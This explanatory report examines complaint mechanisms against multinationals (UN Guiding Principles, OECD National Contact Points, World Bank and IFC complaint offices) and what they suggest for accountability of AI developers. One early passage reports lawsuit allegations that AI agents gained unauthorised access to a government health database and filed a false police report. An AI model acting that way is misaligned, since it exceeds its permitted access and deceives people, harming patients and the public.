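# What complaint mechanisms against multinationals teach about holding AI developers accountable

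## What is a complaint mechanism, and what counts as a remedy?

A multinational enterprise is a group of companies, linked by ownership or contract, that does business in more than one country. People harmed by one, such as a worker sacked for joining a union or villagers whose river its mine pollutes, can complain to a court, a government office, a bank that financed the project, or the company itself. Any established procedure for handling these complaints is a complaint mechanism. Official texts call it a "grievance mechanism". The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), the standard most of the field uses, define the term broadly enough to cover both courts and company hotlines. Under the same definition, a grievance needs no legal basis and can rest on a broken promise or a community's sense of fairness.

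Governments have tried to set standards for multinationals since the 1970s. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, adopted guidelines for them in 1976. Every government that adheres to the guidelines must now run a National Contact Point (NCP), an office that handles complaints. Development banks, unions and companies have since added their own complaint mechanisms.

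### Why multinationals are hard to hold to account

Much of the difficulty starts in company law. The UN human rights office's *Improving accountability and access to remedy* (2016) describes "separate corporate personality", a doctrine recognised in most if not all legal systems, which treats each company as a person distinct from its owners. Suppose a parent company in one country owns a mine operator in another, and the mine poisons a river. The villagers have a claim against the operator. To claim against the parent, they must show more than that it owns the shares, such as its own negligence in managing the subsidiary or a statute that puts the duty on the parent. This matters most when the subsidiary is bankrupt, dissolved or short of money, because a claim against the parent may then be the only one worth bringing. When the report was written, the law on this was still unsettled in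 many countries, and that uncertainty itself added cost and delay.

Getting a remedy through the courts is harder when a case crosses borders. The courts where the harm happened may be weak, and the courts where the company has its headquarters may refuse the case whatever its merits. OHCHR found that it was so unclear which state should act that there was a real risk none would. Claimants also need money, a lawyer willing to take their case and, where each loss is small, a way to sue as a group.

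Suppliers are even further removed from the company. A clothing brand may own none of the factories that make its clothes, and the factory workers have no contract with the brand. Under the United Nations principles, a company can cause a harm, contribute to it (for instance by setting delivery dates that a factory can meet only with forced overtime), or be directly linked to it through a business relationship. A company that causes or contributes to harm should provide a remedy or cooperate in one. A company that is only linked to the harm need not provide a remedy, but it should use its leverage, meaning its power to make the supplier change. A brand's responsibility to provide a remedy therefore often depends on whether it contributed to the harm. Trusgnach and Martin-Ortega (2022), in *Remedy for human rights violations in global supply chains*, concluded that most people harmed in these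 chains get no effective remedy, and that company-led audits and corrective plans often leave out the workers concerned. Since the mid-2010s, France and several other jurisdictions have passed due diligence laws to address part of this gap.

People harmed by frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, now meet similar obstacles. In November 2026 four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents involving AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own: one gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health database, and another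 sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. An Australian patient with records in such a database, like the villager below the mine, has no contract with the company, which is headquartered abroad. The supplier problem also arises when one firm trains a model, a second builds a product on it and a third uses the product to screen job applicants, who may never learn that software rejected them. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, in *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), described existing routes to remedy as "struggling to keep up". Its report is about organisations that buy and use AI, but it adds that the same human rights duties apply at every stage of a system's life, including development.

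### The Guiding Principles and the forms of remedy

The political scientist John Ruggie, whom the UN appointed as Special Representative in 2005, spent six years on research and consultation before the Human Rights Council unanimously endorsed his 31 principles in June 2011. They create no new obligations in international law. They rest on three "pillars":

- States have a duty to protect people against human rights abuse by businesses, through laws, regulation and courts.
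- Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, which includes human rights due diligence: a continuing process of finding, preventing, tracking and accounting for harm.
- People who suffer abuse must have access to an effective remedy. Courts form the core of this pillar, and other mechanisms supplement them.

Remedy in this vocabulary means both the process of seeking redress and the thing a person gets at the end. OHCHR separates the two in a guide to the third pillar, the United Nations' *Access to remedy in cases of business-related human rights abuse* (2024), and sorts the end results into five forms. Take the worker dismissed for joining a union. Restitution gives her the job back. Compensation covers the wages she lost. Rehabilitation might mean medical care or counselling if the episode made her ill. Satisfaction covers things like an apology in which the employer admits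 the facts. A guarantee of non-repetition is a measure that stops the same thing happening again, such as a change in the company's rules or a court injunction. (The nonprofits suing the AI developers want this last form. An injunction would pay nothing to anyone an agent has already harmed.)

A good remedy often combines several of these. OHCHR says it should be prompt, adequate to the gravity of the harm, and effective in ending the abuse and restoring the person's position as far as possible. The harmed person's view counts heavily in deciding whether a remedy is enough, so the guide does not prescribe in the abstract what one should contain.

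The Guiding Principles count punitive sanctions, such as fines, among the forms that remedy may take, and a fine can give a victim some sense that the authorities recognise the wrong. But the money normally goes to the state. OHCHR accepts that a fine may hold a company accountable in the eyes of the public without being a remedy for the people the company hurt most. A regulator's record of penalties is therefore poor evidence of what complainants received.

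### What makes a mechanism effective

Principle 31 sets eight criteria for mechanisms outside the courts. The first seven apply to all such mechanisms, and the eighth applies only to those that companies run or help to run. The examples below mostly adapt suggestions in OHCHR's guide.

| Criterion | What it asks for | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legitimate | Users trust it, and someone answers for its fairness | An outside panel decides cases in which managers have a stake |
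| Accessible | People know of it and can use it | A free phone line takes complaints in the workers' own language |
| Predictable | The procedure, timetable and possible outcomes are public | The operator publishes a deadline for each stage and keeps to it |
| Equitable | Complainants can get information, advice and expertise | A worker sees the company's written reply and can answer it before any decision |
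| Transparent | The parties hear about progress, the public about performance | A yearly report gives the number of complaints rejected, and why |
| Rights-compatible | Outcomes accord with international human rights | Staff check that a land settlement does not leave out women |
| A source of continuous learning | The operator uses past cases to prevent new harm | Repeated complaints about one recruiter lead the company to drop it |
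| Based on engagement and dialogue | Users help design it, and the two sides work towards a solution | Workers' representatives help write the rules, and a mediator runs the talks |

The eighth is there because a company cannot credibly judge a complaint against itself. If dialogue fails and someone has to decide, the principles call for an independent third party.

Ruggie's team tested an early version of the list in a pilot project and revised it, so the criteria draw on some practical experience. OHCHR describes them as a minimum and warns operators against choosing only the easy ones. But they are a standard for design, and most of them concern process. Only rights-compatibility directly concerns the outcome for the complainant. A hotline could answer in nine languages, meet every deadline, publish careful statistics and still leave the dismissed worker without a job or a payment.

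### Who runs the mechanism, and what happens if the company refuses

The Guiding Principles divide mechanisms into courts, other state bodies, and everything outside the state. A person deciding where to complain would find it at least as useful to know what happens if the company will not take part or comply.

| Who runs it | Example | If the company refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Court | Villagers sue a mine operator over a polluted river | A judge can order payment or an injunction, and the state enforces the order |
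| Customs authority | A campaign group reports forced labour at a factory | Officials can hold the factory's goods at the border |
| State regulator | A labour inspectorate looks into unsafe machinery | Depending on its powers, it can fine the company, suspend a licence or bar it from public contracts |
| State mediation office | An NCP offers talks between a union and a company | The office can publish a statement but cannot order payment |
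| Lender | A development bank's complaints office examines a dam that the bank financed | The bank can hold back money, if it chooses to |
| Company | A brand runs a hotline for its suppliers' workers | The complaint stops there unless the worker has another route |
| Industry or certification scheme | A scheme hears a complaint about a plantation that carries its label | The scheme can withdraw the label or expel the member |
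| Contract between companies and unions | A union takes an unsafe factory to arbitration | Where the contract provides for it, an arbitrator's ruling binds the company and courts can enforce it |

Who runs a mechanism does not determine how much power it has over a company. State-run mechanisms include both an inspectorate that may be able to shut a plant and an NCP that cannot make a company take part in talks. A private contract can be stricter than a government office if the company has agreed in advance to binding arbitration. OHCHR mentions that arbitration may suit some cases better than mediation, such as unlawful dismissal, where workers need their jobs back at once.

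Customs authorities and lenders can put pressure on a company's trade or finance, but somebody still has to turn that pressure into a remedy, such as a payment or a repaired well. Detaining a shipment can get a factory owner to act quickly, but it can also leave the factory without enough cash to pay the workers who complained.

Mechanisms also depend on one another. OHCHR observes that having working courts available often affects whether people get a remedy, even when they prefer to settle elsewhere. A company may accept a settlement that a mediator records as a success in large part because it expected to lose a lawsuit.

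### Four outcomes, and the complaints nobody made

Success rates for complaint mechanisms often run together four different events:

1. **Complaint accepted.** The office decides that the complaint falls within its rules and deserves examination.
2. **Agreement reached.** The two sides settle on terms, with or without a mediator.
3. **Policy changed.** The company alters a rule or practice.
4. **Harmed person compensated.** Money, or its equivalent in a restored job or returned land, reaches the person who suffered the harm.

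Suppose an office receives 100 complaints and accepts 60. Of these 60, 25 end in an agreement, 15 lead to a change of policy and 5 lead to compensation. The office could truthfully report a success rate of 60%, 25%, 15% or 5%, depending on which outcome it counts as success. It could also divide the 5 cases of compensation by the 25 agreements and report 20%.

The four are not successive stages either. A company may rewrite its dismissal policy but give nothing to the worker whose case prompted the change, or pay her quietly without changing its practices. An arbitrator can award compensation even if the parties reach no agreement. Apologies and medical care are also remedies, but they are left out of the fourth count unless someone records them separately. Confidential settlements may be missing from every count, so published figures for compensation may be too low.

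A second problem lies in who complains. The UN's list of barriers includes not knowing that a mechanism exists, language, literacy, cost, distance and fear of reprisal. None of these falls evenly. A migrant worker whose visa depends on her employer has more to lose than a salaried engineer with the same grievance, and she is less likely to appear in the statistics. If we leave aside people who get a remedy without complaining, the arithmetic is:

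share of harmed people who get a remedy = share who complain × share of complainants who get a remedy

If a company harms 1,000 people, 20 complain and 10 receive compensation, the mechanism has a success rate of 50%, but only 1% of the people harmed have been compensated. Few published figures allow the second calculation, because nobody knows how many people were harmed.

The bias can run in either direction. Advocacy groups with few staff probably put their effort into well-documented cases, which would make a mechanism look better than it would on an average grievance. But easy disputes tend to be settled on site, so an office in a distant capital may see mainly the bitter ones. The bias also distorts comparisons between mechanisms. One that rejects doubtful complaints at intake will show a higher rate of agreement among those it keeps, while one that makes complaining easy will receive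 more weak claims and hear from more frightened people, and may have worse figures as a result. OHCHR recommends that operators publish the number of complaints they received, the number they rejected and on what grounds, and the outcome of each completed case. Readers can use those figures to correct for rejections at intake, but not for the people who never complained.

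## What happens to complaints made under the OECD Guidelines?

The OECD Guidelines are recommendations from governments to companies. Their eleven chapters cover topics including human rights, employment, taxation and consumer protection. National Contact Points (NCPs) date from 1984 and at first only promoted the Guidelines. Since 2000 they have also handled complaints, which official documents call "specific instances". Fifty-two countries now have an NCP. Anyone in the world can complain to one about a company that operates in or from the NCP's country. Cambodian villagers, for example, can complain to the NCP in London about a British organisation, although Cambodia has no NCP.

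### The five steps

Each NCP writes its own rules, though three still had none at the end of 2025. The OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026), an annual review of the NCPs' work, sets out five steps for handling a complaint.

The first applies only when a case involves more than one adhering country. The NCPs concerned decide which of them will lead. In 2025, NCPs closed 15 cases in which the company had its headquarters in one adhering country and the problem arose in another. The NCP in the headquarters country led two thirds of them. According to the OECD, this is partly because NCPs and parties tend to seek policy changes at head office rather than intervention at the site. Such changes may prevent future harm, but they do little for people already affected.

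The next step is the initial assessment, in which the lead NCP decides only whether the issues deserve further examination, not who is right. If they do, it offers its "good offices", which means helping the two sides talk, usually through a mediator. The parties normally agree on terms of reference before the talks begin. The NCP then publishes a final statement, whether the talks succeeded, failed or never started. The statement may contain recommendations, and some NCPs add a determination, a finding on whether the company observed the Guidelines. The fifth step is follow-up, in which the NCP checks, often about a year later, what has resulted from the agreement or the recommendations.

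A complaint can reach a final statement without mediation, as one about Uber did. Uber runs its international business from Amsterdam, and in April 2021 the International Alliance of App-Based Transport Workers complained to the Dutch National Contact Point (NCP) about drivers' pay, hours, safety and "deactivation", in which Uber shuts a driver out of the app. The parties could not agree on terms of reference for mediation, so the NCP examined the issues itself and published its final statement in May 2025.

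The National Contact Point (NCP) found against Uber on three points. Uber had not done proper due diligence on drivers' earnings, despite a significant risk that they fell short of a living wage. Its deactivation practices did not meet the Guidelines' standards on transparency, non-discrimination and grievance mechanisms, and the NCP considered this more serious because of the risks of algorithmic decisions and the allegations of racial bias. Uber had also not given drivers and their representatives enough say in decisions that affected them. The NCP made recommendations, including on a living wage, and planned to follow up after a year.

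The National Contact Point (NCP) had no power to restore accounts or award lost earnings to drivers whom Uber had locked out in 2021, though they might well have felt vindicated. NCPs also cannot fine a company or make it attend talks. The Accountability Toolkit's *NCP Complaint Pathfinder*, a guide for people considering a complaint, warns that NCPs cannot compel compliance even when they publish a finding.

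### How many complaints end in agreement?

NCPs received 120 complaints in 2025, more than double the previous record of 58. They closed 56. The table lists the OECD's figures for the year in order. Where the OECD gives only a percentage, the number of cases is calculated from it.

| Stage | Cases | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Received in 2025 | 120 | Reported count |
| Closed in 2025 | 56 | Reported count |
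| Of those closed: rejected at initial assessment | 26 | Reported count |
| Of those closed: accepted, then concluded | 30 | Reported count |
| Accepted cases that went to mediation | 12 | 40% of 30 |
| Mediated cases that ended in agreement | 3 | 25% of 12 |
| Agreements of all kinds | 7 | Reported count |
| Determinations | 7 | Reported count |

The first row covers a different set of complaints from the others. Cases that NCPs concluded in 2025 had taken 29 months on average, so most of the 56 must have begun well before that year, and dividing the seven agreements by the 120 new complaints would be a mistake. One in eight of the closed cases ended in agreement, or a little under one in four of those that NCPs had accepted.

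Mediation accounts for only three of the seven agreements in the last few rows. The other four presumably came about in some other way, such as direct talks between the parties. The OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct in a changing landscape*, the review for 2024, also counted seven agreements. Four of those came from mediation, and in two other cases the parties settled outside the NCP process. Filing a complaint may have pushed them to settle, but it is hard to know how much credit the NCP deserves.

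Agreements are often confidential, and the OECD says they may include compensation, a plan for further dialogue, or improvements in the company's due diligence. The annual figures therefore don't show how many of the seven agreements included a payment.

The share of mediated cases that ended in agreement fell from 73% in 2023 to 57% in 2024 and 25% in 2025. Over the same period, more companies took part. Refusal by the company accounted for 64% of the failures to agree in 2023 and 39% in 2025. Companies that would once have refused may now be attending without intending to settle, but the numbers are too small to give this explanation much weight. There were eight agreements in 2023, four in 2024 and three in 2025, and two more in 2025 would have raised that year's rate from 25% to 42%.

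Cases take much longer on average than the 12 to 14 months the Guidelines suggest. The 2025 average of 883 days was the shortest in four years but still about twice the suggested time, and two cases took more than 66 months. A worker who lost her job at the start of such a case would wait more than five years for it to end, and the resulting document could not restore her job.

### Who gets through the door

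Individuals filed 71% of the complaints in 2025, up from 23% a year earlier, while the numbers from unions and NGOs barely changed. NCPs are also least likely to accept complaints from individuals at the initial assessment. Of the cases that closed in 2025, NCPs had accepted 86% of the 14 from NGOs, 63% of the 8 from trade unions and 39% of the 28 from individuals. The OECD suggests that people who file alone have trouble building a viable case and may misunderstand what an NCP can deal with, which seems plausible.

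How much evidence an NCP should require before accepting a complaint has long been contentious. *Remedy Remains Rare* (Daniel, Wilde-Ramsing and colleagues, 2015) reviewed the first 15 years of complaints for OECD Watch, a network of more than 100 civil society groups. In one of its examples, opponents of the Mirador copper mine in the Ecuadorian Amazon complained to the Canadian NCP in 2013. The NCP rejected the complaint as unsubstantiated without asking them for further information. In another, the UK NCP accepted part of a complaint about the Phulbari coal mine in Bangladesh, which threatened to displace up to 130,000 people, but rejected the main allegations because they concerned future harm. The NCP relied on the company's assurance that it would deal with the effects. The report argues that NCPs should ask for credible evidence at this stage instead of proof, and should accept complaints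 about harm that has not yet happened.

In 2025 the NCP network had the equivalent of 93 full-time staff, fewer than two per NCP on average. Individual offices ranged from a tenth of a full-time post to seven posts. NCPs took in 64 more complaints than they closed that year, so the backlog grew. Five offices received just over half of the new cases. Some NCPs have asked for training in how to handle AI-generated complaints, but the OECD does not attribute the surge to such complaints. It attributes the surge partly to greater publicity.

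### After the final statement

When talks fail, the final statement is usually all the complainant gets. In 2025, NCPs made recommendations in 96% of the cases that ended without agreement. They issued determinations in seven of these cases, all against the company. The OECD reports that the share of such cases with determinations rose from 12% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, but its review for 2024 put that year's share at 22%, or five cases, which would make the rise much smaller.

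Recommendations matter only if someone acts on them, and NCPs often do not check. Sixteen of the cases that they concluded in 2024 came with plans for follow-up. In 2025 NCPs reported following up on recommendations in six cases. The OECD concedes that this is fewer than one would expect. Some of the 16 may simply not have been due yet, because NCPs tend to wait a year, but the results of the six are not encouraging either:

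- In two cases the company had carried out every recommendation.
- In two it had carried out none.
- In the last two the NCP recorded what each side told it and drew no conclusion.

In one year, NCPs confirmed that two companies had followed every recommendation made to them. Others may have complied without anyone checking. Complainants who want to know have to find out for themselves, often from another continent, and the company has no duty to answer them.

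### Four disputes that ended in agreement

The annual figures say little about what a complainant actually gained. Individual cases do better, and they differ a great deal.

In 2021, the year of the military coup in Myanmar, the Norwegian telecommunications company Telenor decided to leave the country and sell its subsidiary there to M1 Group, a Lebanese investment company. The Dutch research organisation SOMO complained to the Norwegian NCP on behalf of 474 civil society groups in Myanmar. They alleged that Telenor had not properly examined the risks of the sale, consulted the people it would affect or disclosed enough about it. Mediation produced a memorandum of understanding, in which the parties agreed to an independent study of Myanmar's information and communication technology and to explore how to set up a fund or similar mechanism to help people there with their digital security.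 They then disagreed about that mechanism, and a further mediation session never took place.

In December 2025, more than four years after the complaint, the Norwegian NCP found that Telenor's continuing due diligence had been insufficient and that the company should take an active part in providing a remedy. It recommended that Telenor keep working on the relief mechanism, including by contributing money. The memorandum would look like a success on a list of outcomes, but it gave people in Myanmar who feared what the authorities might learn from their phone records only an agreement to study the problem and explore a solution.

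In the Bonsucro case, by contrast, the finding came before the agreement. Bonsucro, which certifies sugar as sustainable, had readmitted the Thai sugar company Mitr Phol as a member despite allegations of human rights violations in Cambodia. Three NGOs complained to the UK NCP in March 2019, and mediation failed. In January 2022 the NCP determined that Bonsucro had breached the Guidelines by readmitting Mitr Phol without adequate due diligence and without using its leverage, but cleared it over its grievance mechanism. The matter was still open when the NCP followed up in September 2024. The parties resumed talks on their own in January 2025 and later told the NCP that they had reached an agreement on the underlying issues.

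The OECD's account does not include the terms, so it is unclear what, if anything, the Cambodian families received. The NCP's influence is also hard to isolate because families had been suing Mitr Phol in the Thai courts. But the finding had been public for three years when the talks resumed, and they resumed shortly after an approach from the NCP.

Another Cambodian sugar dispute did lead to a payment. ANZ, an Australian bank, had lent money to Phnom Penh Sugar, a company that villagers accused of taking their land. Two of the NGOs from the Bonsucro case, Inclusive Development International and Equitable Cambodia, complained to the Australian NCP in 2014. The NCP published a critical statement in 2018. ANZ agreed only after that, in February 2020, to give its gross profit from the loan to help the affected communities and to strengthen its human rights policies. The payment was based on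 what the bank had earned, not on what the families had lost. That probably made the sum easier for ANZ to accept, since it could pay without conceding liability for the land, but the families' losses may have been many times larger.

Heineken's case was quicker. Its Congolese subsidiary, Bralima, had dismissed workers in the eastern city of Bukavu between 1999 and 2003, during the civil war, when a rebel movement controlled the area. In late 2015 a group of 168 former workers complained to the Dutch NCP, which had jurisdiction because Heineken is headquartered in Amsterdam. They reached a settlement in 2017, about 18 years after the earliest dismissals. Advocates of the NCP system often cite the case as a success, and it was one in the sense that the workers received money. But the parties kept the amount confidential, so outsiders can't judge whether it was adequate.

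In the two cases where the company paid, it could work out the full cost in advance. ANZ could calculate a definite sum from its own accounts, and Heineken faced a closed list of former employees. Telenor faced a risk to millions of customers, with no obvious way to decide who should be paid or how much. Knowing the full cost makes a company's decision easier, though these are only a handful of cases and they differed in other ways, including the campaigns around them.

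### The case for the system and against it

Supporters first point out that the system is accessible. NCPs charge no fee, complainants don't need a legal cause of action, and the system covers places that few courts would. Since 2000, NCPs have dealt with problems in more than 110 countries and territories. The 2025 complaints arose in 56 countries, 24 of which do not adhere to the Guidelines. A complaint can also lead to an official finding about a company when no court in the country where the harm occurred would have made one.

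Some governments add a little pressure by linking trade support to how companies respond to complaints. The OECD's *Promoting Responsible Business Conduct through Trade and Investment* describes the rules in Canada and Germany. Canada's NCP can recommend that the government withdraw its trade support from a Canadian company that refuses to take part or does not engage in good faith, and that state export agencies withhold future support. German officials take constructive participation into account when they grant support or choose companies for trade missions. These rules could matter to an exporter, but they concern how a company behaves during the complaint, so a company that takes part constructively can keep its support even if it pays nothing. And in 2025 only 17% of NCPs told the officials who decide on such benefits how companies had engaged with complaints.

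OECD Watch disputes that the process is cheap. Daniel and colleagues called it prohibitively expensive for many communities, because complainants may have to pay for translation and for travel to a mediation in the company's home country. Some complainants also risk their safety. A few months before their review came out, an indigenous leader who had campaigned against the Mirador mine was found dead. The circumstances were unclear, but he was the third vocal critic of the mine to be killed in recent years.

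The 2015 review mainly criticises the results of complaints. It covered 250 complaints that communities, individuals and NGOs had filed since 2001, leaving out those from trade unions. SOMO's announcement of the findings, *OECD watchdog calls for reform of failing complaint system*, reports that three of them, about 1%, led to an actual improvement in conditions for the victims. Another 13% had some beneficial result, such as a better company policy.

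The 1% figure calls for some care, because OECD Watch's members bring complaints themselves and the review rests mainly on documents and on 16 interviews, 12 with NGOs and 4 with companies. Daniel and colleagues acknowledged that their information on outcomes might be incomplete, because often neither the NCP nor the parties had followed up. A bigger problem is that 80 of the 250 cases had been filed since the start of 2013, and some were still pending at the time of the count. The ANZ case was one of the recent ones, and ANZ's payment came five years later. Counting after every case had finished would have given more than three, but the total would have to be much higher to change the conclusion.

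Later reviews are more favourable in tone but measure different things. OECD Watch's *Report finds only two OECD Natl. Contact Point cases brought by NGOs* (2019) counted two NGO cases that had led to a remedy in 2018. Its *State of Remedy 2024* counted agreements instead. NCPs had helped to bring about three in the community and NGO cases that concluded that year, and the parties reached a fourth outside the process. An agreement does not necessarily improve anyone's conditions, so comparing these four with the three in 2015 does not prove progress. In *State of Remedy 2025* (2026), OECD Watch accepts that many complaints have contributed to remedy and changed business practices. It still puts binding government regulation first among the changes it wants, arguing that voluntary standards alone do not make companies act responsibly.

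It has clearly become easier for NGOs to get a complaint accepted. In 2015 OECD Watch objected that NCPs rejected far too many cases outright, but by 2024 it found that they accepted the overwhelming majority of those from civil society. Governments have also adopted some of the changes OECD Watch asked for. Since the Guidelines were updated in 2023, NCPs have had to undergo regular peer reviews, in which officials from other NCPs inspect their work, and they should now also follow up on agreements and recommendations. Peer review seems to get results on smaller matters. Eight NCPs reported in 2025 that they had fully carried out 53% of their reviewers' recommendations and partly carried out another 37%, but they struggled with those that required more staff or a new structure.

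Governments disagree about whether NCPs should issue determinations. Over the three years to 2025, only seven NCPs issued any in the cases they closed. Others, including those of Brazil, South Korea and the United States, have taken the view that their job is to help the parties agree and that judging a company's conduct would get in the way. Their concern is reasonable, because it is harder to confide in a mediator who may later publish a verdict, and complainants who expect a favourable verdict have less reason to compromise. But if a company knows that no finding will follow, it loses very little by refusing to talk. OECD Watch has argued since 2015 that NCPs should investigate and make a finding whenever mediation fails. The two Cambodian cases give this some support, since in both the company or scheme settled after the NCP had published its criticism. The Uber finding has not yet had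 a similar effect.

### Complaints about technology companies

In 2025, 13 complaints concerned the information and communication sector, making it the third most common after manufacturing (21) and finance (15). Its share was nearly double the average since 2011, and it displaced mining from the top three. One of the complaints, from an individual about a company's due diligence and treatment of workers, was the first the Egyptian NCP had received.

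The sector includes telecommunications companies as well as social media and AI businesses, and the OECD does not say how many of the 13 complaints concerned AI. It expects the NCPs' role in cases about developing and using AI to evolve, now that it has adopted due diligence guidance on the subject.

The Uber case is the most useful precedent here for someone harmed by an AI system. The Dutch NCP applied the Guidelines' general standards on discrimination, transparency and grievance mechanisms to decisions made with the help of algorithms, without needing special rules on AI. But Uber was using software to manage its own drivers. If another company had built a developer's model into a product, a complaint against the developer would first have to establish how the developer was connected to the harm.

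The choice of NCP would also matter. Several leading AI developers have their headquarters in the United States, whose NCP does not determine whether companies have observed the Guidelines, and the NCP in a company's home country usually leads cross-border cases. A complainant elsewhere could argue that the company also operates in a country whose NCP does publish such findings. Two French members of parliament took a similar route in June 2023, when they complained to the French NCP about Shein, a Chinese-Singaporean fashion retailer with no headquarters in a country that adheres to the Guidelines. Their complaint concerned working conditions, environmental harm and the treatment of consumers. Shein took part in mediation, which failed, and in September 2025 the NCP found that it had not observed several provisions of the Guidelines, although it had made efforts to formalise its sustainability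 policy. Shein disputed the analysis, and the NCP planned to follow up on its recommendations six to twelve months later.

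## Do complaints about projects financed by development banks do better?

Development banks lend to governments and companies, mostly in poorer countries, for projects such as roads, dams and power plants. The loan agreement normally includes environmental and social conditions, and the bank can stop paying out if the borrower breaks them. An NCP has no contract with a company and no money to withhold from it. Many development banks also run a complaints office, whose investigators can read the bank's own files on a project, while an NCP has to rely largely on what the two sides choose to send it.

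But the investigators examine only whether the bank followed its own policies when it approved and supervised the loan. They do not decide whether the company broke the law or owes anyone money.

### From the Narmada dam to two complaints offices

The World Bank's board created the first of these offices, the Inspection Panel, in 1993, after a scandal over the Sardar Sarovar Dam on India's Narmada River, which the Bank had helped to finance. In 1992 an independent review accused the Bank of "gross delinquency" in applying its own rules for protecting people and the environment, and concluded that the project threatened the livelihoods of hundreds of thousands of people, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Citizen complaint mechanisms in the World Bank Group* (2003). In the Panel's anniversary history (2018), Eveline Herfkens, the Dutch member of the Bank's board at the time, says that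 after Narmada "there was no way to avoid the Inspection Panel". The Panel started work in the summer of 1994.

The Panel covers the World Bank's own lending, which goes to governments. Companies borrow from the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank Group's private-sector arm. Campaigners pressed for a similar office at the IFC, and in 1999 the Group's president appointed the first Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO), according to the CAO's *2025 Annual Report* (2025). Complaints about multinationals therefore usually belong with the CAO.

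Complainants whose case is eligible can choose between two routes, which Accountability Counsel's *IFC MIGA Complaint Pathfinder* sets out. (Accountability Counsel is a nonprofit that advises communities on these complaints.) In dispute resolution, the CAO helps them negotiate with the company. If talks fail, or the complainants don't want them, the case goes to compliance:

1. The CAO appraises whether the issues merit an investigation.
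2. It investigates whether the IFC followed its policies, and makes recommendations.
3. IFC management writes an action plan in response, which the board approves.
4. The CAO monitors what the IFC does, sometimes for years.

The CAO can recommend compensation in step 2, but it cannot order the IFC or the company to pay.

The Panel handles complaints about government projects in a similar way. Any two or more affected people can complain, and Bank management has 21 days to respond. According to Devex's *What you need to know about the World Bank's Inspection Panel*, the Panel then recommends whether to investigate, and the board decides. Since 2020, a separate Dispute Resolution Service has offered mediation as an alternative.

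A lender can do a lot about a complaint if it is willing to use its power. After a complaint about sexual abuse linked to a project in Uganda, the World Bank accepted nearly all the allegations, drew up a plan to repair the harm and suspended lending to the country until it made reforms, according to the Bank Information Center (2026), a Washington group that monitors the Bank. A government that expects to keep borrowing has to take a suspension seriously, but a company that can get its money elsewhere may not.

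### What happened to 1,644 complaints

The best outcome data come from Accountability Counsel's *Charting the path of every single complaint* (2024), which traced complaints to 18 development bank mechanisms between 1994 and 2023. Excluding active cases, it covers 1,644 complaints. The percentages for the later stages are calculated from its counts.

| Outcome | Complaints | Share of the 1,644 |
| --- | --- | --- |
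| Closed almost immediately after filing | 700 | 42.6% |
| Closed after registration | 329 | 20.0% |
| Closed after the eligibility assessment | 125 | 7.6% |
| Reached compliance review | 282 | 17.2% |
| Review found that the bank broke its own policies | 188 | 11.4% |
| Reached dispute resolution | 175 | 10.6% |
| Dispute resolution ended in agreement | 121 | 7.4% |
| Known to have been monitored until the bank carried out all recommendations | 11 | 0.7% |
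| Known to have been monitored until the parties kept all commitments | 20 | 1.2% |

Only about 30% of complaints got past the preliminary stages. For many of the rest, especially those from before 2020, the bank gave no public reason for closing the case. When it did, the reason was often that the complaint fell outside the office's mandate, the complainants had not tried other routes first, or the bank's funding had ended.

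Complaints that got further did well on paper. Two thirds of compliance reviews found against the bank, and 69% of mediations ended in agreement. That agreement rate is far above the NCPs' 25% in 2025 but slightly below their 73% in 2023, so the banks' mediators are not clearly more successful.

None of these figures measures remedy. The last two rows come closest, with at most 31 cases, or under 2% of the total. Accountability Counsel often had no data on what followed the other findings and agreements, so some of those may also have helped people. But a bank can also carry out every recommendation by rewriting its manuals, which may not help the people who complained. Accountability Counsel represents complainants, so it has an interest in showing that the system fails them, though the high figures it reports for findings and agreements suggest that its account isn't purely hostile.

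The CAO's own statistics have the same gap. The CAO (2025) reported that in the year to June 2025 it closed 18 cases, five of them by agreement, and that the IFC adopted 88% of the CAO's compliance recommendations in action plans. But an action plan is only a promise to act, and two of the CAO's best-known cases depended on what the IFC did after making one.

### Tata Mundra

In 2008 the IFC lent $450 million to Coastal Gujarat Power, a subsidiary of India's Tata Power, for a 4,150-megawatt coal plant near the port of Mundra. Fishing families from a Muslim minority lived in tents on the nearby shore for eight or nine months a year. In June 2011 their association complained to the CAO that the project was harming fish stocks, polluting the air and cutting them off from the places where they caught and dried fish.

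The CAO's 2013 audit found that the IFC had not examined the risks thoroughly enough and had paid too little attention to vulnerable communities. The World Bank and the IFC dismissed the findings, as Chakravartty (2013) reported in *IFC erred in funding Tata Mundra power project*. The IFC still published an action plan that November, but it consisted mainly of studies, such as those of air quality, fish catches and coastal biodiversity, with remedies to follow if the studies found harm. The CAO had wanted a quick, "expressly remedial" response, worked out with the families. It judged the IFC's actions insufficient in 2015 and again in 2017. The company drew up a livelihood plan for 24 people who fished on foot, but the CAO found that the plan's criteria left others out.

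In September 2018 the company repaid the loan early. The IFC then stopped work on the action plan.

Budha Ismail Jam and other villagers had already sued the IFC in Washington in 2015. The IFC relied on a 1945 US law that gives international organisations the "same immunity" from lawsuits as foreign governments. That immunity was almost complete in 1945, and the lower courts dismissed the case. In February 2019 the Supreme Court reversed them by seven votes to one in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*. It held that the law gives international organisations only the immunity foreign governments have today. Since 1976, people have been able to sue foreign governments in the United States over some commercial activities.

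The ruling made lawsuits against development banks possible, but it did not help the villagers much. The lower courts dismissed their case again because it rested mainly on conduct in India, and the exception required commercial activity with a close enough connection to the United States. The appeal failed in 2021, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a second time in 2022, so no court decided whether the IFC owed the families anything.

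The CAO finished a draft of its last report on Mundra in early 2019 but held it back during the litigation. It published the *Third Monitoring Report* (2025) more than three years after the litigation ended. The Centre for Financial Accountability (2025), an Indian advocacy group, accused the CAO of concealing crucial evidence from the Supreme Court. The report probably would not have changed the outcome of the case, because the courts were deciding whether anyone could sue the IFC and never considered what it had done at Mundra. But the delay deprived the families of an official finding they could have used elsewhere.

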